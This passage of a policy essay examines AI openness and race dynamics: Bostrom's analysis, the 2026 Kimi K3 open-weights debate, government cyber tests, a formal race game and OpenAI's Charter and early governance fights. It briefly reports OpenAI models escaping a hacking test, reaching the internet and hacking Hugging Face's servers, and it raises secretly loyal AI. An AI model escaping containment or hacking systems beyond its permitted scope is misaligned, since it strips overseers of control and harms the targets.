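In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judged openness differently for the near and the distant future. In the short term he favoured almost any kind of openness. Publishing code lets more people use existing methods at almost no cost, although the gain was small because so much AI research was already public. Over a somewhat longer period, a law or custom that forced all companies to publish might reduce their spending on research, since they would profit less from new ideas. A single laboratory that chose to be open would probably speed up progress, and he expected faster progress to do more good than harm for some time.

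His long-term worry was that openness would leave the leading developers closer together when they were about to build superhuman AI. If a developer needs another six months to make a finished system controllable, it can wait without losing its lead when its nearest rival is a year behind. If the rival is two months behind, waiting means giving up the lead, perhaps to one that won't do the extra work. A safety measure that makes the AI run a hundred times slower causes the same problem. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

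Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness would make a small group less likely to capture the future. But openness would also make a singleton (a single power governing the world) less likely, and he thought its absence might be catastrophic. If some future technology makes destruction much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers may have no way to stop all of them from using it. How much weight this concern deserves depends a lot on who would run the singleton. Someone who expects a tyranny could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning about AI races and still prefer a world with many powers.

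He also questioned whether many AIs would restrain one another for the benefit of humans. Many modern humans competed with one another, but this did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. If every developer starts from the same published code, all the AIs may have the same flaw and fail together. The many-agents argument holds only if the agents are independent as well as equal, and openness tends to make them more alike.

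Sutskever proposed starting open and closing later. In Bostrom's analysis, this approach has an advantage because early research would have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous, so publishing it does little harm. But a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness.

Bostrom preferred a compromise in which developers would be open about their safety methods, goals and governance. Outsiders could then help with safety and monitor a laboratory without learning how to build its system. Safety researchers disagreed among themselves. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values in a few hands.

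### OpenAI closes and Moonshot opens

OpenAI became less open in stages. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November. It licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in 2020, and its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted even the model's size. Altman now thinks the fears about GPT-2 were overblown, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, but its most powerful models remain closed, as Wheatley (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*.

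The companies that tested what happens when anyone can have a strong model were mainly Chinese. The most striking case is Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company backed by Alibaba. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and released its parameters eleven days later. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot admitted that the model performed worse overall than the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the difference.

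The difference was small on many tests. Moonshot AI published results for nine coding benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on three of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven. These comparisons probably favor Kimi K3 slightly, because one of the benchmarks was Moonshot's own and Anthropic's safeguards caused some of Fable 5's tasks to be run on a weaker model. Even so, anyone could now download a model competitive with products from two of the world's most valuable start-ups.

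Running Kimi K3 takes a lot of hardware. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only about 104 billion of them at each step, which keeps down the running cost, but all of them have to be held in memory. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. A university or a medium-sized company could manage this, but hardly any individual could at home.

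Most people who use Kimi K3 will therefore pay somebody to run it for them. Willison counted seven providers on the day of release, most charging the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. The licence also requires any company that sells access to models and has taken more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. So Moonshot still has some control over the model's commercial use, though much less than OpenAI has over ChatGPT.

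### The open-weights letter of 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington as well as Silicon Valley. American officials suspected Chinese laboratories of building their models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, and the Trump administration considered sanctions. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) described the two companies as allies in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspected regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

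Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which asked the government not to restrict open models prematurely. They argued partly on commercial grounds, saying that start-ups, universities and hospitals could build on a strong model without training one, and that customers could avoid depending on a single supplier. They also revived the founders' argument, writing that competition keeps the gains of AI from ending up "in a few hands" and that having only a few closed models creates single points of failure. They acknowledged that nobody can recall a released model, but argued that defenders need AI comparable to the attackers'.

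The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the first list of signatories. OpenAI and Google signed within days. By early August the list had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and Musk's SpaceX, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had refused to sign.

The signatories asked the government to leave open models alone but did not promise to release any themselves, so OpenAI could sign without opening its best models. Many also stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out such chips. *Cui Bono*, an essay on the interests behind the letter, also describes an appeal to the White House, made on behalf of 179 start-ups, that presented access to cheap foreign models as necessary for their survival. The signatories may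 still be right, but the length of the list is weak evidence that they are.

Amodei explained Anthropic's refusal in a post on the company's website on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, broad access does not favour defenders in biology, where the consequences would be worst.

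Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chips for China and action against large-scale distillation. *Cui Bono* notes that these policies would also protect Anthropic's investment in its own models. The same tests would probably be harder on open models. If a closed model can design viruses well, its developer can monitor users and block certain requests. The developer of an open model can't do this once people have downloaded it, so it might have to cancel the release, which may well be the right outcome. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar, with several tiers of release and a risk assessment to decide how open each model should be.

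Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, rejected both the open-weights letter and another from the same week, in which more than 1,300 people, organised by employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to slow frontier AI. In his view, the first would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life, while the second could make a few companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. He is partly right about the open-weights letter, since a hospital that downloads a free model still needs chips or a cloud provider, and its patients still have no say. But he leaves out that the hospital can keep using the model whatever the developer does next, which limits the developer's power.

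### Attackers and defenders

Open models are already good enough to be useful to criminals. In joint tests described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI institutes asked Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, so the result applies to small, badly protected organisations rather than to banks.

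The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code, while Kimi K3 produced no such attacks.

Cost matters as much as skill when attackers want to try thousands of targets. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, compares prices. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, which didn't get as far. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and when it did, the testers asked again.

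These tests measure what open models could do for an attacker, not how often attackers use them. According to AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

An incident in July supports the case for spreading AI capability widely. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models but still won't sign* reported that some of OpenAI's most advanced models, all closed, had broken out of a test of their hacking abilities, reached the internet and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to respond with the help of a closed commercial model, but that model's safety guardrails blocked the work. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model, which helped because no other company could refuse permission to use it. This is close to what Altman had imagined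 in 2015, although it is one case, and GLM-5.2 helped after the attack rather than preventing it.

AISI found that the open models it tested were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and it described this delay as time to prepare. Defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards. This protection depends on defenders having better AI than everyone else, whereas the protection Brockman had in mind depended on everyone having about equally good AI. If open models caught up completely, the most capable companies would lose their advantage over the public, but defenders would also lose their head start over criminals.

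### How far open models restrain the leaders

Open models put pressure on the leading companies. The Chinese model Kimi K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). That makes it harder for a leading company to charge whatever it likes for ordinary work. Researchers also benefit from open models because they can examine their internal workings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

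The pressure has limits, though. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reported in late July that business customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices, and that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Plenty of customers apparently think the best model is worth much more than one that is nearly as good.

Open models may do more good as a fallback. A customer who can move to one is less exposed to a supplier that raises prices, changes its rules or disappears. In the summer of 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Nobody can withdraw an open model such as Kimi K3 from people who have already downloaded it.

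Having an open model to fall back on doesn't help much against a developer that keeps its best AI to itself. A customer who wants to write software only needs a model good enough for that job, but a country or rival resisting a takeover needs one good enough to stop the leader. Kimi K3's results on the Chrome flaws suggest that even a strong open model can be far behind at the kind of task that matters most in such a contest.

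### A model of one's own or an account with a company

Altman still talks about concentrated power much as he did in 2015. In August 2026 he told the podcast Relentless that the current fight was between AI authoritarianism and liberty, and that trading liberty for safety had always been a net loss in the long term. He promised, News Anyway reported, "We are going to put this in the hands of people." Later that month, according to Wheatley, he told the podcaster David Senra that people should "deeply control the future", and worried that those most afraid of losing control of AI would take liberty away to protect the world.

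Sam Altman's proposal for spreading AI widely has changed. In 2015 he told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI's AI would be open source and usable by everyone, instead of only by Google. He now mostly proposes giving people access to a service. The Decoder observed that the principles he published for OpenAI in 2026 do not offer competing providers as the alternative to concentration.

Access through an account is very useful because it lets people get medical explanations, write software or start a business without owning the hardware, and almost nobody could run a frontier model at home anyway. It also has a safety advantage. The company can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw a dangerous model, none of which is possible once the parameters are public. But this trades some liberty for some safety, which Altman says he opposes.

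The same controls give the company power over its users. It can raise the price, refuse a request, read what people ask, change how the model behaves or close an account. It can also keep a stronger model for itself. Somebody who has downloaded a model isn't subject to these controls, though the model may be a bit worse.

Brockman's argument requires many agents that could act against any bad actor, including the company that made them. Giving a hundred million people OpenAI accounts does not meet this requirement, because they all use models that OpenAI can alter or switch off. If somebody at OpenAI gave those models a secret loyalty, every user would have the same compromised assistant. The users could help one another against an ordinary criminal, but they would need an AI from somewhere else to resist OpenAI.

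## Whether another laboratory reduces the danger or quickens a race

OpenAI's founders started the laboratory because they wanted advanced AI to come from somewhere other than Google. One objection is that adding a laboratory creates a race. Bostrom warned that a leader with a rival close behind can't stop to work on safety without risking its lead. An attempt to prevent a monopoly could therefore cause a disaster that a monopolist would have had time to avoid.

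### The race as a game

The objection was in print before OpenAI existed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned it into a mathematical game.

In the game, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.4 scores 0.3. It loses to a less capable team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.4.

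After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. In the example, the chance of disaster is 90 percent, compared with 60 percent if the stronger team had won.

A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Musk told Brockman in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news, so his *e* was presumably high.

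The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions raises a team's score by as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 5, it raises the score by only a fifth of that gap.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s* and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

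1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it expects to gain ε*se*/µ.
2. It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be more likely to cause a disaster by ε. It expects to lose ε/*n*.
3. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the teams settle there.

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With *e* and µ both at 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so their own carelessness harms them less often, but the gain from edging ahead stays the same. A lone team would have nobody to beat, so it would choose complete safety.

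### Two teams and five

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know more.

- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) when it is above.
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is below *e*. When µ is above *e*, one adds (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

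These formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| Whose capability the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams add the most danger when cutting corners is a good way to get ahead, and may add little when ability matters much more. If teams know only their own capability, five can even be slightly safer than two, because weak teams are the ones that cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. At this level of enmity, though, that happens only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to 5 percent and can't fall much further. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports a link between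 being behind and taking risks.

Real developers are probably closest to the bottom row. They publish test results and can use one another's products, although each also has unreleased models. In that row, extra teams always add danger, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best when there are more teams.

Enmity between teams affects the risk about as much as the number of teams does. With µ at 5 and everyone's capability known, two teams with an enmity of 1 run a 19 percent risk, nearly as much as five teams with an enmity of 0.5. So a rival founded out of distrust is a particularly bad one to add.

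### A race with two, three or four companies

The economist Li Gan built a more detailed model with today's companies in mind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all.

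| Laboratories | Length of the period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule on research | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so the model's comparisons are more informative than its absolute risk levels. Gan also assumed that extra laboratories add no danger if everybody keeps the same pace, so the risk in the table rises only because the laboratories hurry. They hurry partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates.

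The risk depends heavily on how strongly the market rewards the first laboratory to arrive. Halving the advantage of a head start would cut the risk with three laboratories from 75 to 49 percent, a slightly larger drop than removing one laboratory would bring. Slowing down would only prolong the danger if researchers learned nothing about safety in the meantime.

### Where the models may be wrong

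In the 2013 game, any added safety slows a developer down. Some safety work has that effect in practice, but customers also want AI that follows instructions and doesn't damage their files. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race with many rounds, in which the public may find out that a developer has ignored precautions and refuse to use its product, so a careless developer can lose users before any disaster occurs.

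Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the winner takes everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the first to build AGI would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage. If finishing second is still worthwhile, laboratories have less reason to take terrible risks to finish first.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts all the firms equally. Even a shared catastrophe may not make firms careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the catastrophe is. If a firm expects its rival to go ahead anyway, waiting doesn't spare it from the danger, so the size of the danger doesn't affect its decision.

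The 2013 game is too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a company in fourth place can have an accident too. It also understates the danger of a monopoly. A lone team in the game knows exactly how dangerous its AI is and takes every precaution, but a real one might be overconfident, or its leader might not much mind if machines replaced people. The game also has no separate outcome in which the AI works perfectly and its owner uses it to rule everyone else, which was half of what OpenAI's founders feared.

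### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI tried to answer the objection in its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

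OpenAI's idea was sensible. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested mergers as the best way to reduce the number of teams, and OpenAI was in effect offering to merge with the leader at the most dangerous moment. The leader would then be further ahead of the remaining teams and could use the extra time to work on safety.

OpenAI's promise to help another project was weak because OpenAI would decide whether that project deserved help. Its founders had created OpenAI because they didn't trust the leading laboratory, so the promise was least likely to apply to the competitor that worried them most. The promise also gave OpenAI no reason to slow down while it was ahead. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating safety would not be enough. It therefore committed itself to competing until it found a leading project it was willing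 to join.

### From the Charter to "Our principles"

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, gives a new list: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The list leaves out the promise to step aside, as *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he didn't explain this omission.

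At most, he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean several companies pausing together, which might do more good than one company standing aside. But he did not specify what would trigger such a period, and OpenAI would not have to give up its own project.

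Altman's first principle is to resist AI's potential to consolidate power in the hands of the few. He also wants democratic processes, and not just AI laboratories, to settle the key decisions. OpenAI had already promised in the first principle of its Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Its view of its own growth has changed more. In 2018 it said it might have to quit the race, whereas Altman now defends buying huge amounts of compute as a way to make everybody prosperous. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that OpenAI had itself become one of the industry's most powerful companies, and that its stand against concentrated power could be a response to political pressure.

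The Charter still formally applies. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Two state attorneys general set conditions. One condition, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), is that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter as the principles it will use, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but in its public policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles.

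The promise to step aside is hard to enforce. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), campaigners including a former OpenAI employee welcomed the conditions as a renewal of the promise. But they pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The earlier structure was stricter. The operating agreement of OpenAI's previous for-profit company, which Not For Private Gain quotes, put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. An attorney general could perhaps still go to court over the conditions, but would have to argue that some rival was both safety-minded and close to AGI, and OpenAI left both terms vague.

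### One rival becomes three

In November 2015 Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. Three weeks later, two hours before OpenAI was announced, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers "to try to kill it". He had heard that DeepMind's people were cornering OpenAI's recruits at a conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the day after the launch OpenAI added $100,000 to the founding team's original $175,000. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to offer new recruits even more, because without the best people in the world they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

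So OpenAI was competing hard from its first day. But a laboratory can compete for staff without neglecting safety, and the bidding had started long before OpenAI was founded. One member of the founding team had already received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory.

Later events are better evidence that OpenAI accelerated the race. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google treated the chatbot as an emergency and merged its two main AI laboratories within five months. People who left OpenAI also founded competitors. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023, saying he wanted a third option besides OpenAI and Google.

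Both companies repeated the reasoning behind OpenAI's founding in 2015, but now counted OpenAI among the laboratories that needed a competitor. Google therefore had three new competitors rather than the one originally planned. In the simplest version of the 2013 game, with *e* and µ set to 1, increasing the number of teams from two to four raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent.

Reports from 2026 describe a race that the people in it find hard to leave. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, argued that the companies race out of fear, nearly always of one another, and that each chief executive thinks he is the one who can be trusted with the technology. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI put its latest internal model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had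 solved it. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, reported that Anthropic had loosened its scaling policy, its rules for matching stronger models with stronger safeguards, and had cited its competitors as a reason. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution of the companies, and its decision is very close to what models of such races predict.

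The companies' leaders don't publicly say that they must be first. Altman wrote on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that nobody should have the ring. On 30 November, he and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes them as wanting an industry in which "many companies can succeed" rather than a race with one winner. They may well mean it, but their company could still fear falling behind its competitors.

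Some sort of race would probably have come without OpenAI, since Google, Microsoft and Baidu were already bidding for researchers in 2012 and Google invented the transformer on its own. OpenAI seems to have made the race start sooner and run faster, but nobody can know by how much.

### Whether a Google monopoly would have been worse

OpenAI's defenders can accept most of this and still reply that leaving AGI to Google would have been worse. Suppose a future in which several companies share control of AI is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and a careful Google monopoly is worth *v*. If adding a rival brings a 50 percent risk of disaster but otherwise guarantees the shared future, it is a good idea only if *v* is below 0.5. If the risk is 10 percent, *v* only has to be below 0.9. If Google alone would have had a 30 percent chance of disaster, the first threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.7.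 Someone who thought Page was careless and that his rule would last forever could reasonably have founded OpenAI even at a high risk of disaster.

But this calculation assumes that a rival would prevent a monopoly. If the first company to build AGI takes everything, as in the 2013 game, a rival only changes who the monopolist might be and makes a disaster more likely along the way. Otherwise, Google getting there first would have been less frightening, and OpenAI had less reason to hurry. The founders' argument works best if a long lead would be decisive but a short one wouldn't. A rival could then help by staying close behind, even if it never won, but it would also create the short lead that worried Bostrom.

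Rivals can also push one another to be more careful, a pressure that a monopolist would not face. In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators to have the same sort of access as employees. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models.

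OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and People Matters reported that it acknowledged that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause counts against the bleakest models of the race, in which nobody ever slows down. But it came in the summer and autumn when OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic were warning of catastrophe, so rivalry probably didn't prompt it. Gan's model also suggests that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors slow down less than it does.

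No such rule exists yet. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Distrust makes a stronger agreement difficult. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article drawing on Reuters, reported that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their leaders to agree on when to slow down, but that Altman and Amodei deeply distrusted each other.

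An agreement would also revive some of the original worry that a few companies would have too much power. When the heads of the four leading American laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September, critics called it a cartel. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argued that the companies feared their competition, and would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from China. He may be too cynical about their motives, given how many of their own employees are frightened. But if the leading companies are allowed to decide together how fast anyone can develop AI, the public loses much of the protection their rivalry was supposed to provide. A government could set the pace instead, provided it didn't depend on the same companies for advice about what was safe.

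## What non-profit ownership can bind, and who controls the non-profit

OpenAI's founders also wanted a laboratory that nobody could own, so they made it a non-profit. But someone can still control a non-profit, and within two years the founders started arguing about which of them would be in charge.

### A corporation without owners

The shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors, share its profits and can sell it to the highest bidder. An American non-profit corporation has no shareholders. It can charge for its work, pay its staff well and end the year with a surplus, but it has to keep that surplus or spend it on its purpose, and can't hand it to the people who run it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the nondistribution constraint in 1980.

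OpenAI was also a charity under federal tax law, so American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, a charity has to dedicate its assets permanently to its purpose, and if it closes, whatever is left goes to another charitable use. The tax authority can penalise insiders who overpay themselves, and in serious cases it can withdraw the charity's tax exemption.

A non-profit's directors have a legal duty to pursue the purpose in its founding documents, so they should turn down even a very profitable product if it would harm that purpose. In most charities of this kind, the existing directors choose the new ones. In November 2015, according to an email published by OpenAI, Altman planned a board of three (himself, Musk and Sutskever) that would elect two outsiders by majority vote, so any two of the three could have picked the outsiders. Musk replied that the structure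 didn't seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better.

A charity has no owners who could sue its directors, so that job falls mainly to state attorneys general, who act for the public. For OpenAI, they are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. They can demand records, sue directors who misuse assets and object to a charity's plans to transfer its property. Donors usually can't sue over a gift unless they attached binding conditions to it, and ordinary members of the public can't sue at all.

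Musk claimed the right to sue as a donor by arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property that the holder must use for a particular charitable purpose. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, his lawyer told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and had sued only after founding a competitor. Because Musk had missed the deadline for suing, which Fortune (2026) gave as three years, the trial produced no ruling on what OpenAI's charitable purpose required.

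### Which fears a non-profit answers

A non-profit is well protected from shareholder pressure because it has no shareholders to demand a higher return, sue the directors for being too cautious or vote them out after a bad year.

Non-profit ownership also makes a sale to a large company much harder. DeepMind's founders wanted to stay independent but still sold to Google. Google couldn't have bought OpenAI in the same way, because there were no shares to buy. The board could have sold the laboratory's property, but only at a fair price. The proceeds would still have been reserved for charity, and two attorneys general would have been entitled to object.

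The law forbids insiders to take a non-profit's profits, but it does much less to stop one of them from controlling the organization. Someone who can choose the directors, or whose donations pay most of the salaries, may control a charity as firmly as an owner controls a company.

A non-profit also can't raise money by selling shares in itself. It depends on gifts, grants, loans and its own earnings. In September 2017 Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, while Brockman and Sutskever thought hundreds of millions possible. Both figures were small compared with the billions they expected their computers to cost.

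A vague purpose is also hard to enforce. An attorney general can use receipts to prove that a food bank's director spent its money on a yacht, but it is far harder to prove that releasing a model, or refusing to release it, failed to benefit humanity. Sutskever thought OpenAI could keep its science secret and still be true to its name, which shows how loosely the wording could be read. Courts also tend to defer to directors who made an honest judgement, so a purpose this broad mostly rules out theft and leaves the important decisions to the board.

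### Four seats out of seven

The founders began discussing a for-profit company in the summer of 2017. Musk told Brockman in July that a non-profit had definitely been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

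Two weeks later Brockman and Sutskever discussed their worries with Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, and she sent Musk a summary on 28 August. Their one fixed demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. They could accept Musk having nearly full control at first, provided that he gave the company five to ten hours a week and that power was certain to spread after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

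The talks continued anyway, and on 4 September Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. Musk also wanted to be chief executive.

In an email to Sutskever on 13 September, Musk proposed that the first investors appoint four directors. He would hold a large majority of those investors' shares. The ordinary shareholders would elect three more, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to about 12 people, or more likely 16 if it really would decide the fate of the world.

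His four seats would have been 57 percent of a board of seven, 33 percent of a board of 12 and 25 percent of a board of 16. He said that 25 percent was the least he was comfortable with, and that he and his allies should probably lose if everyone else on the board was truly against them.

Under the plan, all but one of the existing directors would have had to approve each new director, so any two could have blocked an appointment. This protected the other founders, because Musk couldn't have packed the board against their wishes. But he would have controlled four votes, so he could have kept his majority for as long as he wanted. Although he may well have intended to give it up, the plan didn't require him to.

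On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered the new company, under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

### The email of 20 September

Brockman and Sutskever were about to commit when they changed their minds. On 20 September they emailed Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts".

They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he said he hated the job. They told him they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when other structures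 were available.

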